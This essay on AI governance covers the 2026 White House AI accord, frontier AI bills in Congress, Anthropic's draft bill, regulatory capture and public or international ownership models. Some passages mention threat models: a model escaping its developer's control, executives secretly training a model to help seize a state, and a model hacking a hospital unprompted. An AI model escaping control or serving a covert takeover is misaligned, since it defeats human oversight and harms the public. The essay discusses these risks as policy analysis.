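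Each company promises to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and ensures that problems are fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single way of testing.

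Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that in December the White House's SI Force gave the companies until the end of the month to hire their auditors. The deadline makes their promise to hire auditors easier to check, because everyone will soon know which companies have kept it. But each company chooses its own auditor and breaks no law if it chooses none. An auditor who thinks a model is dangerous can tell the board committee, and the company then decides what to do. The accord gives nobody outside the company the power to block a model.

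This explains why companies that disagreed about the Standards Authority could all sign the accord. The accord makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely, which is close to Zuckerberg's position. Amodei called it only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

The auditors would also look for only a limited kind of problem. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the companies' pledge to ensure that their technology "behaves as intended". A model that hacked a hospital without instructions would fail this test, but one that misled voters because its owner wanted it to would pass. The accord therefore mainly helps companies control AI, and does much less to help the public control the companies.

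### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI by 4 December 2026. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills would bind companies and would not override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act, led by Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive. It relies on independent organisations to evaluate companies and sets no binding federal safety standards. Under the version introduced in July, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). *11 AI Bills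 Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the July version would also have replaced frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which a company needs the regulator's approval before it can release an advanced model. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a company can go ahead unless the secretary intervenes.

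Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models even before internal use, so a company could not avoid scrutiny by keeping its best model to itself. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of any model he or she considered unacceptably dangerous. The government's AI testing centre, CAISI, could limit how fast a company's models improve and require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The bill would also make developers liable if their models harmed third parties through actions the developers did not intend.

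Anthropic circulated its own draft bill privately until Politico revealed it in October. Amodei had argued in June for mandatory testing (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026), which the draft would require. Independent evaluators would review each large developer and report any imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Developers could pay these evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

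Anthropic's draft bill would make it hard to block a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says blocking one would require a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

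These grounds do not cover one danger that Davidson and colleagues describe. If executives secretly trained a model to help them take over a state, the developer would still control the model, so the draft would apply only if their plan also involved a biological weapon or a large enough cyberattack.

The table applies the definition from *Who Can Say No?* to people outside the company.

| Power | Embedded evaluators | White House Accord | Bills in Congress | Anthropic's draft |
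|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Yes, with access like an employee's | Yes, as far as the company's auditor can see | Yes, through independent or government evaluators | Yes, through registered evaluators |
| Challenge | By reporting concerns | By reporting to the company's board | Through a regulator that can act | Through the Commerce Department |
| Stop | No | No | Yes | Yes, if a judge agrees |
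| Reverse | No | No | Partly | Partly |

The last row is marked "partly" because a government can order a company to withdraw a model that runs on the company's own computers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model or undo a cyberattack. For decisions like these, the power to intervene must exist before the model is released. The AI Kill Switch Act, another bill introduced in July, would require developers of advanced AI to maintain ways to shut down their systems, which would help only if somebody also had the authority to use them.

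None of this was law in December 2026. The Democrats had just won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But Trump has repeatedly rejected new regulation. If he vetoed a bill and every member voted, its supporters would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override the veto.

### Promises, contracts and laws

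Even if every company signed the accord, admitted evaluators and took their advice for ten years, a republican would still say that the companies hold arbitrary power, because each could dismiss the evaluators in the eleventh year. Anthropic has already withdrawn earlier promises about when it would slow down or stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that if the company came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". He may mean it, but Anthropic would still be the one to decide whether AI could be built safely.

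Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, makes a similar point about Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model because of the risk of cyberattacks. She accepts that people see the decision as an attempt to be responsible, but argues that a system is not a safety regime if it depends on which chief executive is in charge.

Amodei reasonably replies that a public promise changes what competitors do. He asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. Staff and customers could punish a broken promise in the same way. This makes it harder for a company to break its promises, which Pettit counts as reducing domination. However, the pressure comes from people the company wants to hire or sell to, so it would weaken if the company moved far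 ahead of its rivals or no longer needed many staff.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose something firmer than a promise, a contract in which companies give an outside supervisor the power to stop them. Each company would bind itself in advance, as Andrea does when she gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard. The power would take effect only once enough companies had signed, so that signing first carried no penalty. There is a precedent in New York, where a clearing house run by the banks inspected its members and expelled those that failed inspection, long before the United States had a central bank. But a company that would lose years of work if stopped could withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. The public would also have no part in agreeing the terms, so a contract would satisfy Lovett more than Pettit.

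A company cannot withdraw from a law without leaving its reach. But a law is still arbitrary if the people it affects cannot contest how officials use it. A company that the regulator blocks will have lawyers and a strong reason to appeal, while someone who thinks the regulator should have blocked a model may have no way to challenge the decision. Regulators can also fail by doing too little. The Swiss financial supervisor had concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

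The proposals differ considerably here. Under Anthropic's draft, if the commerce secretary were a friend of the company, no other federal agency could ask the judge to act. The draft would also override some state laws, although Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law. Leaving stronger state laws in place would give residents another set of officials to turn to. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would let injured people sue without the regulator's permission, though only after the harm had happened. For a republican, these provisions matter as much as the power to block a model.

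### Regulatory capture and expertise

Regulatory capture means that a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to oversee. A captured regulator can be worse for the public than no regulator, because its approval reassures people and may protect established companies from new competitors. American aviation regulators let Boeing check its own aircraft, and two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. Payment can also corrupt oversight. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions, and Andersen approved its accounts until both firms collapsed. Anthropic's rule that payment must not depend on the result would help only partly, since an evaluator who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the company.

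AI companies are well placed to capture a regulator because they employ so many of the experts. Hatheway reports that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector, and that private owners hold nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Academics often need the companies' computers for their research, which affects what they study. Hatheway therefore objects to federal reviews that companies help design. According to ETV Bharat, industry insiders doubt that CAISI has the expertise or money to examine the most advanced models properly.

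Capture can extend beyond a regulator's staff to the president. In November, Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive during a scandal over his relationship with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Lau and colleagues report that he returned 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the board. A regulator who knows that the president wants to protect an executive will need unusual independence to act against that executive's company.

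Self-regulation would leave the companies judging their own work, which is the same problem that capture would create. Some people favor it because the companies know most about the technology, but Boeing is an example of the harm that can result when a regulator defers to a manufacturer's expertise, so it doesn't support deferring more. Paying regulators from an industry levy and making them wait before they take jobs at the companies would reduce their dependence on the companies, but they would still need the companies' cooperation to understand the systems they were inspecting.

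Rules can also be expensive for small companies, and Meta's allies might raise this objection to the Standards Authority. According to Baker Botts, the framework behind Anthropic's draft would apply only to developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research spending exceeds $1 billion. These thresholds largely spare newcomers. Overriding state laws is harder to justify, because if companies captured the federal regulator, a state's regulator might be the only one left to object.

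### Whether supervision can keep up

Companies can change their practices much faster than Congress can legislate, and Amodei argues that companies should set standards while legislation is under way. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models at twice the earlier pace. If AI companies continue at that pace, they will make as much progress in those 18 months as they used to make in three years.

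Testing takes time as well. Suppose a company finishes a new model every four months and an outside team can keep up because it needs only three months to review each one. If AI then cuts the time to build a model to two months, the company will finish six models a year but the team will complete only four reviews. A larger team could review several models at once, but each review would still take longer than building the next model. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish their build and review times, and to state in advance which checks they must finish before taking the next step. They regard the comparison as a warning sign, not a measure of safety, because the length of a review doesn't show how good it was.

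Voluntary standards are faster to adopt, but companies can abandon them just as quickly when a competitor pulls ahead. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports Schiff's view that profit and international competition make voluntary restraint hard to sustain. The need for speed is therefore a good reason to begin with promises and contracts and to give a regulator emergency powers early, but not to rely on promises permanently.

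### The power of a licensing state

A regulator that can refuse a licence also becomes a gatekeeper. Under the MONITOR Act, an AI company would need approval to release its next advanced model, so a president with influence over the regulator could ask for something in return, such as more favourable answers about the government. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that officials may punish a company for refusing their terms. A company that feared losing its licence might give in before anyone threatened it, and its users would never find out why the model had changed.

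But the government already has much of this power. CNA reports that Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, and Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A statute could make the state's power less arbitrary by specifying when officials may block a model, requiring them to give reasons and letting companies appeal. A statute that confirmed the power without limiting it would make matters worse.

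It is hard to decide how precisely a law should state the grounds. "Unacceptably dangerous" leaves a lot to the secretary's judgement, and a hostile secretary could apply it to almost any powerful model. Anthropic's figures of $1 billion and 50 people are much clearer, but officials would have to estimate damage that has not happened yet, and companies would also know how much danger the law allows.

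Requiring a judge's approval raises a similar problem, because it protects a company from a vindictive secretary but could delay an urgent stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend, with a fast right of appeal. They also suggest reviewing the supervisor's decisions not to act. Suppose the secretary could halt a model for seven days without a court order. A wrongful order would set the company back a week, while a dangerous model would stay off long enough for a judge to examine the evidence. The secretary could still misuse the power, especially by issuing one order after another, so the law would need to forbid repeated orders on the same evidence.

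### The five questions

These arrangements deal mostly with whether a company may build or release a dangerous model. A company could pass every safety test and keep all of its power to close a customer's account, raise its prices or change how a chatbot discusses politics.

A company can abandon a promise and suffer some embarrassment, or break a contract and accept whatever penalties it sets. To escape an American law, the company would have to give up a large market and move staff and data centres abroad. The public has no comparable way to opt out, because a dangerous model could harm people who never used it.

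Under the White House Accord, the final check is a committee of the company's own board. The bills would add officials who answer to an elected government, and courts that could overrule them. People in other countries could not vote for those officials, which is one reason 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI in September, as Stan reports.

As long as executives can ignore what evaluators tell them, each company still has identifiable people who dominate others. If the Standards Authority became powerful, its three founders might also jointly dominate smaller developers. Competition adds pressure that no executive controls, because a company that slows down alone may lose its place to one that doesn't.

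The commerce secretary would be the most likely new dominator. Splitting supervision among independent evaluators, a regulator, courts and state governments would make it harder for one official to abuse the power to block models. It would also delay justified blocks, unless one of these bodies could act alone for a few days.

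## Public, collective and international ownership

A regulator can stop an AI company from releasing a dangerous model, but the company still decides what to build next and keeps the profits. In *Collective ownership of AI*, Furendal (2024) argues that citizens can then only react to the companies' decisions or try to limit them. He asks whether the public should own some of the technology instead.

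Furendal uses "collective ownership" to mean giving property rights to the state or to another body that the public controls. Nobody can own AI in general, since it is a set of mathematical methods, but OpenAI can own a particular model and decide who may use it. He also warns that owners do not always have control. Shareholders own a listed company while its managers run it, and a dictator who nationalises an industry gives the public no say in it.

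### Four arguments for collective ownership

The most familiar argument starts from the fact that AI companies trained their models on text, pictures and music made by other people. In 2022, users noticed that image generators often imitated Greg Rutkowski, a digital artist who had put many fantasy pictures online with detailed descriptions. A licensing scheme could pay artists like him, but it would do little for everyone else, because one person's data are almost worthless on their own. Services that sell people's data for them earn most users only $5 to $15 a month.

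Furendal therefore treats the data as a commons, a resource everyone owns jointly. Thomas Paine argued in the 1790s that the earth was common property, and that those who fenced it off owed everyone else compensation. On this view, AI companies have fenced off much of human culture. Furendal accepts that the argument supports only compensation, which a grant or a basic income could provide without changing who owns the companies.

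Furendal argues that automation cuts the income tax that pays for the welfare state. He thinks taxing capital or land more heavily might work instead, but many people regard redistribution as taking what somebody else has earned. If citizens owned part of the AI companies through a fund, they would be collecting their own dividends. He puts less trust in a "windfall clause", by which companies promise to give away part of any enormous profits, and expects it to remain an empty promise.

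The other two arguments concern democracy. The first is that boards and managers make decisions about AI that affect everybody, although no electorate has authorised them to. Even if they happen to want what the public wants, the public has no way to hold them to account. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued that the case for governing states democratically applies equally to companies, and Furendal thinks it is especially strong for companies that build AI.

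The last argument is that rich AI companies could stop democratic institutions from working. Their power is easy to see when they lobby for weaker rules, but harder to see when a government never proposes a tax because it expects them to move their investment elsewhere. Furendal finds this the most compelling argument for collective ownership.

### Why redistribution would not be enough

In the example of the three AI companies that pay much of a country's tax, a basic income would give ministers more reason to fear that one of the companies might leave. A public fund with enough votes at that company could block the move. This is why Furendal thinks the last argument requires a change of ownership, while higher taxes and benefits could satisfy the argument about data.

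He adds that companies might become powerful enough to undermine any regulation. But companies that can defeat a safety law can probably also defeat a law that takes away their shares, which would cost them far more. Collective ownership is therefore a remedy available to governments that are still more powerful than the companies. It might then last longer than regulation, since a company would have to persuade the government to give up a valuable asset. Many governments, however, have privatised companies they once owned.

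Furendal gives little attention to antitrust law. Breaking up the three companies would also weaken each one's threat to leave, without giving the state any shares. A breakup would work less well if only a very large company could afford to build the best models.

### Data and innovation

Furendal considers two objections. The first is that data, unlike land, are non-rival, so one person's use leaves as much for others. An AI company that copies a website does not remove it. A critic could compare the data to a stream on which a company builds a power station. The company owns the electricity because it did the work, and the water still flows on to anyone else who wants to build a power station.

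Furendal replies that the first companies collected human writing while it was plentiful and cheap, whereas latecomers will find a web full of AI-generated text. AI may also take readers and income from the news organisations whose articles made the models good at writing. He relied partly on research suggesting that models get worse when they train on other models' output. Since then, a shortage of human writing has not stopped AI companies from improving their models quickly.

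His reply shows that early companies gained an advantage over later ones, but not that they owe the public half their shares. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) objects that "influence does not create ownership", since every new technology borrows from older ones. Anyone who agrees can still accept the argument about protecting democracy, which would apply even if the companies had paid for all the text they used.

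The second objection is that private enterprise produces innovation, which public ownership would slow down. Furendal answers that private research already builds on publicly funded science, and that curiosity would lead many engineers to join a public project as ambitious as the Apollo programme. He also thinks voters should decide how fast AI develops. They might choose to go quickly, or object to several companies spending huge sums on models of roughly similar quality.

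Money is a bigger obstacle than he suggests. He reports that Google's Transformer model cost about $900 to train in 2017, and its Gemini Ultra model about $190 million in 2023. Anthropic raised more than $107 billion when it listed its shares in 2026. The United States or the European Union could match that sum if voters agreed, but most countries could not do so alone.

### A public option

A public option is an AI service that the government provides to everyone at a fixed, reasonable price, alongside private services. The agency running it would decide how its model behaves. Voters could hold the ministers responsible for the agency to account, and a user who disliked the model could go back to a private supplier.

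Of all these proposals, a public option gives the state the least power over people, because nobody has to use it. It also reduces private suppliers' power over their customers. In the invented case of the firm with a 4 million switching cost, a compatible public model would protect the firm as much as a private rival would, and no investor could buy it and raise the price. But if the public model fell years behind, it would not be good enough to switch to, and the firm would again depend on its private supplier.

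India has intervened earlier in the supply chain. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) reports that the Indian government gives domestic AI companies public money and computing power, and may take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI. This creates more suppliers, but they are still private. Furendal suggests prizes as another possibility. A public body would choose a problem and pay whoever solved it, on condition that anyone could use the resulting model for free.

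### Citizens' funds and sovereign wealth funds

A fund can give the public a share of AI companies' profits, a vote on what those companies do, or both. OpenAI has proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and give every citizen a stake. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admits that the gains could otherwise concentrate in a few firms, including OpenAI.

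Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to have votes as well. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that his bill would impose a one-time tax, paid in shares, that would give the public half of each AI company with more than $200 million in annual sales. Seven commissioners would use the votes to block decisions that harm Americans, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The president would nominate them from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would have to confirm them.

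President Trump also likes public stakes, but he has acquired them without asking Congress. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that he announced a stake in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, days after calling for its chief executive to resign. Trump said the chief executive had agreed to his suggestion that Intel hand over 10 per cent. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* reports that Altman suggested a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI and in each of its main rivals.

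| Stake | Share of the company | Power over its decisions | Who would use that power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's fund | 50% of each large AI company | Votes and seats on the board | Seven commissioners |
| Altman's suggestion | 5% of each leading AI company | Not specified | A government-run fund |
| Intel | About 10% | No seat on the board | The administration, informally |
| U.S. Steel | A single "golden share" | A veto over some decisions | The administration |

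The U.S. Steel deal shows that a government can get control of a company without owning much of it. A large stake can also bring little control. A fund that held half of Anthropic's ordinary shares would have only about a quarter of the vote on most shareholder matters, because the founders' special share carries 50.1 per cent. Sanders's commissioners could outvote the founders only if the law also changed that arrangement.

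A public stake could make a government more reluctant to regulate. Sanders's office values his fund at $7 trillion and says that 5 per cent of it would pay everyone more than $1,000 a year. If a new safety rule cut the companies' value by a tenth, the fund would lose $700 billion and each person about $100 a year. Voters might accept that loss for the sake of safety, but the companies could use it to campaign against the rule. According to Roll Call, the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends, and many AI companies make no profit. That would give the commissioners a reason to push for profits sooner.

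Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told CBS News that a referee should not have "a personal stake in the teams". A government that owns part of one chipmaker may treat that company's rivals worse when awarding contracts or licences. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics of such deals overlook their civic benefits. Those benefits depend on who holds the shares. In June 2026 Dolan, in *Automatic for the people?*, calculated that the government's stake in Intel had grown from $10 billion to $50 billion, but left open how the government might use its influence as a shareholder. Intel's staff and customers cannot find out either, because no statute sets the terms.

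Sanders's fund would have such a statute. But citizens could not vote the shares themselves or dismiss a commissioner, and a president whose party controlled the Senate could fill the commission with allies as seats opened. The complaint in the Washington Examiner's headline, *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy*, is fair. Choosing some commissioners by lot, or letting citizens elect them, would make the fund harder to capture. So would publishing the reasons for every vote and letting people challenge them in court.

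Sanders does not expect ownership to replace regulation. In September, he also proposed a bill to ban superintelligence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

### Cooperatives

A cooperative belongs to its members, who normally have one vote each. Members may be its workers, its customers or the people whose data it uses. Scholz and Tortorici ask in *Cooperative AI?* whether AI could become a tool of solidarity if such people owned it. The Living Library reports that only a handful of AI cooperatives exist, most of them large agricultural ones.

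A farmers' cooperative could run an open-weight model on its members' harvest data, and the members could vote on who else may see the data. Those who lost a vote could try again next year or leave. But the cooperative could not raise the billions needed to train a frontier model, so it would depend on some company to keep publishing open-weight models.

If OpenAI's or Anthropic's employees owned their company, they could raise far more money, and an executive could not easily dismiss safety researchers who had their colleagues' support. The rest of the public would gain little. Furendal notes that a worker cooperative does not help people who have lost their jobs to AI. When OpenAI's staff overruled its board in 2023, they restored a chief executive who was not answerable to ChatGPT's users before or after his return.

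### Nationalisation

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs should not own it. Democracies generally don't let private citizens, however responsible, keep nuclear weapons, so the argument would be hard to reject if AI became comparably dangerous.

Kalash doubts that many democracies will seize an AI company outright. He thinks nationalisation has already begun gradually, through subsidies, export controls, government contracts and small shareholdings. This may be worse for freedom than a formal takeover, because parliament has to debate a takeover and can attach conditions to it, while an official can, without leaving any record, pressure a company that needs an export licence from him.

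In a nationalised company, ministers or the president would decide what the models do. Courts, legislators and voters could provide a real check on them, but the government would need less cooperation from others. When the Pentagon wanted Claude without limits on surveillance, it had to ask the company. If the government owned Claude, the president could order staff to remove the limits, and citizens might never hear about it. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for this kind of control.

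Nationalisation would also do nothing for most of the people AI affects. Furendal points out that taking over Silicon Valley's companies might empower Americans but would leave the rest of the world without influence. A hospital in Kenya can now choose among several American suppliers with different interests. After nationalisation, it would be dealing with the US government whichever supplier it chose.

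### A CERN for AI

Several governments could own a laboratory together. CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva, began this way in 1954, after twelve European countries signed a treaty to build a laboratory that none of them could afford alone. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he had always dreamed of scientific collaboration as AGI came near (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026).

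The European Union has adopted the name "CERN for AI". Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’* reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised to copy CERN's success when she announced €200 billion of AI investment in 2025. Switzerland, which hosts CERN, might not be able to join fully because it is outside the EU. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the Commission's plans fall far short of CERN, which rested on a binding treaty. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) presents a call by Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens for one research centre with CERN's independence, instead of computing centres scattered across the continent.

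A European laboratory of this kind would add a supplier, competing with American and Chinese companies. A single laboratory that replaced the companies would be far more powerful. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines the arguments for and against merging the Western companies. A merger would probably reduce racing between them, and one organisation with a government's help might guard its models better against theft. But the merger might also prompt China to speed up.

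But the merger would remove much of what restrains each company now. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice wrongdoing, such as someone secretly making a model loyal to themselves. The merged laboratory would not have to sell its best models to keep up with competitors, so the rest of the world might get worse ones. It would also work more closely with the government, leaving fewer independent centres of power.

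Careful design could soften these effects. Many companies could sell versions of the laboratory's models, and its founders could forbid it to lobby politicians or buy media companies. Forethought replies that the people who control the laboratory could drop these protections, while a company that stops competing loses its customers. It is very uncertain, but its best guess is that a single project would be "probably net bad". A republican has reason to agree, since the protections would depend on people who had little to fear from breaking them.

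But if one company were about to win the race and gain a monopoly anyway, as in the scenario Altman described to his staff, people would be safer under a laboratory that several governments controlled, because the governments could obstruct one another.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes an international project with a monopoly on developing AGI, designed to prevent the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. The model is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* argues that Intelsat is a better model than CERN because most uses of AGI would be commercial rather than scientific. Countries would have votes in proportion to their investment. The United States would run the project from day to day, and other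 members would have a say on a few important decisions.

Tying votes to investment is more realistic than giving every country an equal vote, since the United States is unlikely to give up its lead for one vote among many. But a country that could not afford to invest would still have no vote on a technology it could not get elsewhere. The companies and governments whose cooperation the plan needs are also not yet persuaded. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage thinks the main obstacle to a CERN for AI is that nobody has worked out a detailed version that suits their interests.

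### An inspectorate

International control does not require international ownership. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether projects met safety standards, and restrict how they deployed and protected their models. It could find large projects by tracking computing power and energy use.

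The companies would keep their models and profits, and smaller companies and open-source projects would not need a licence. The inspectors would deal only with risks to humanity's survival, and individual countries would decide matters such as what an AI may say. These limits make the inspectorate much less dangerous than a world laboratory, because an inspector who can stop a training run but cannot build, sell or rewrite a model has little to gain by abusing that power.

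*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that the world lacks political will and enforcement, not research, so countries should first agree on a treaty forbidding the most dangerous AI projects and then set up a body to verify compliance. Enforcing such a treaty would be difficult. North Korea expelled International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb four years later. An AI inspectorate would have even less time to react, and it would depend heavily on the United States and China, where the most powerful projects are.

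Like the bills in Congress, an inspectorate would leave the companies' ordinary power over customers, voters and workers alone.

### Open weights

Publishing models' weights spreads power without creating a new authority. The best open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones, so many customers already have an alternative.

How much open weights help depends on what people want to democratise. *4 ways to think about democratizing AI* summarises Elizabeth Seger's distinction between democratising the use of AI, its development, its benefits and its governance. Open weights spread use and development, but they give nobody a say in whether a company trains a more dangerous model next year or publishes that one too. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* makes the same point about the first project to build AGI, which could hand power back by publishing its models but would be free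 not to.

Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues, in *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, criticise companies for using the language of democracy without providing collective governance. They begin with the Gilbert U-238 Atomic Energy Lab, a 1950s kit that let children experiment with real uranium. The kit made uranium available to almost everyone, which nobody would now call a good way to govern nuclear materials.

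The danger of making model weights public is misuse. *Democratising AI* mentions an AI tool that people could easily have repurposed to find new toxins for chemical weapons. A company can close the account of a user who tries this with a hosted model, but no company, inspector or court can switch off every copy of a model whose weights are public.

In Gädeke's terms, an attacker with such a model would usually have opportunistic power over victims, as a mugger does, rather than the settled position of a master. This distinction doesn't make the attack any less deadly, but it means that open weights can reduce domination while increasing another kind of harm. A theory of freedom alone is not enough to decide how to trade one off against the other.

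Staged release is a sensible compromise. A developer could give access first to a few testers, then to paying customers, and publish the weights once outsiders had examined the risks. Customers would have a slightly older model to fall back on, and the newest hacking tools would not reach everyone at once. The compromise stops working once even last year's model could help someone build a biological weapon.

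### Whether profit-seekers are safer than officials

Tim Worstall, writing for the Adam Smith Institute, a British free-market think tank, would privatise all AI. If AI will create vast power, he wants people who love money to have it. He argues that they eventually have enough Ferraris or yachts and leave everyone else alone, whereas people who love power keep finding new things to license and register. He quotes C. S. Lewis: "It may be better to live under robber barons than under omnipotent moral busybodies."

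The case against public ownership has some merit. Unlike companies, officials can tax and imprison people, and a customer can leave a company more easily than a citizen can leave a country. Companies can also lose power that looked permanent. Reason magazine notes that politicians wanted to treat Facebook as a public utility in the 2010s, and that teenagers then drifted away from it.

However, Worstall describes what the masters would want, and a slave is still a slave when the owner wants nothing more that day. His account of motives also fits the AI companies poorly. OpenAI and Anthropic were founded to benefit humanity, and their leaders fought over who would control AGI when neither company had any profits. These leaders resemble the people Lewis feared more than they resemble robber barons, and if Lewis was right, their good intentions are a reason for stronger checks.

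His warning about officials still holds despite this reply. A ministry with a monopoly on AI would give the busybodies Lewis describes the power to enforce their views through the police. This is a reason not to transfer the companies' power to the state intact. Public options, inspectorates and minority stakes avoid such a transfer.

### Whether AI needs more democracy

Objections to public control need not favour the companies. In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that AI creates no need for legitimacy that such participation would meet, and that participation would duplicate existing institutions and use up resources in ways that lead to injustice. He also argues that it would overlook some moral problems, create others, and be the wrong response to the injustices that prompt calls for it. He would instead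 make the officials who carry out collective decisions more democratic.

Much of this is persuasive as a criticism of citizens' panels on every new model. People with free time would dominate the meetings, and a majority could approve a system that treated a minority badly. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to sceptics in general. They argue that eight common objections to democratising AI rest on misconceptions, but grant that it may have drawbacks.

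Furendal would dispute the claim about legitimacy, since nobody authorised the companies' managers to make decisions for everyone. But he and Himmelreich disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. A commission that votes a public fund's shares, or an agency that runs a public model, is part of the administration that Himmelreich wants to improve, and neither requires mass meetings. Furendal's strongest argument supports Himmelreich's programme, because better officials will achieve little if AI companies can frighten the government out of acting. Pettit asks that people be able to challenge a decision and have it changed, not that they participate constantly. A well-designed tribunal can offer this to someone who has never attended a meeting.

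### The five questions

Public ownership would let a government decide what AI to build, whereas a regulator can only forbid some of what private owners choose to build. The government could then make choices that the bills in Congress don't cover, such as whether to design AI that replaces nurses or AI that assists them. It could also decide how the country's most popular assistant answers questions about the government itself.

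Users could leave a public option at least as easily as a private service. A citizen could not sell a share in Sanders's fund or withdraw from a nationalised company without emigrating. An international project with a monopoly would leave people no alternative, even abroad.

If a government owns advanced AI, voters can check it through elections, but elections are slow and foreigners cannot vote in them. Member governments would check an international body, though mostly on behalf of the countries that paid for it. Of these arrangements, cooperatives give their members the most direct control but leave outsiders with the least. If a model's weights are released openly, the only check on how people use them is to catch misuse afterwards.

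If AI were nationalised, the power to dominate would lie with a president, while under a sovereign fund it would perhaps lie with a majority of the commissioners, such as four out of seven. Open weights might leave no one able to dominate others, though people without chips would still depend on those who had them.

A single public laboratory carries the greatest risk of creating a new dominator, because it would hold both the companies' technology and the state's force. Power could instead be divided among an inspectorate that owned nothing, several suppliers including a public one, and a fund whose managers citizens could remove. Each would hold less power than the single laboratory and could expose abuses by the others. This arrangement would be slower and more expensive, and would need governments to act before the companies became too strong to resist.
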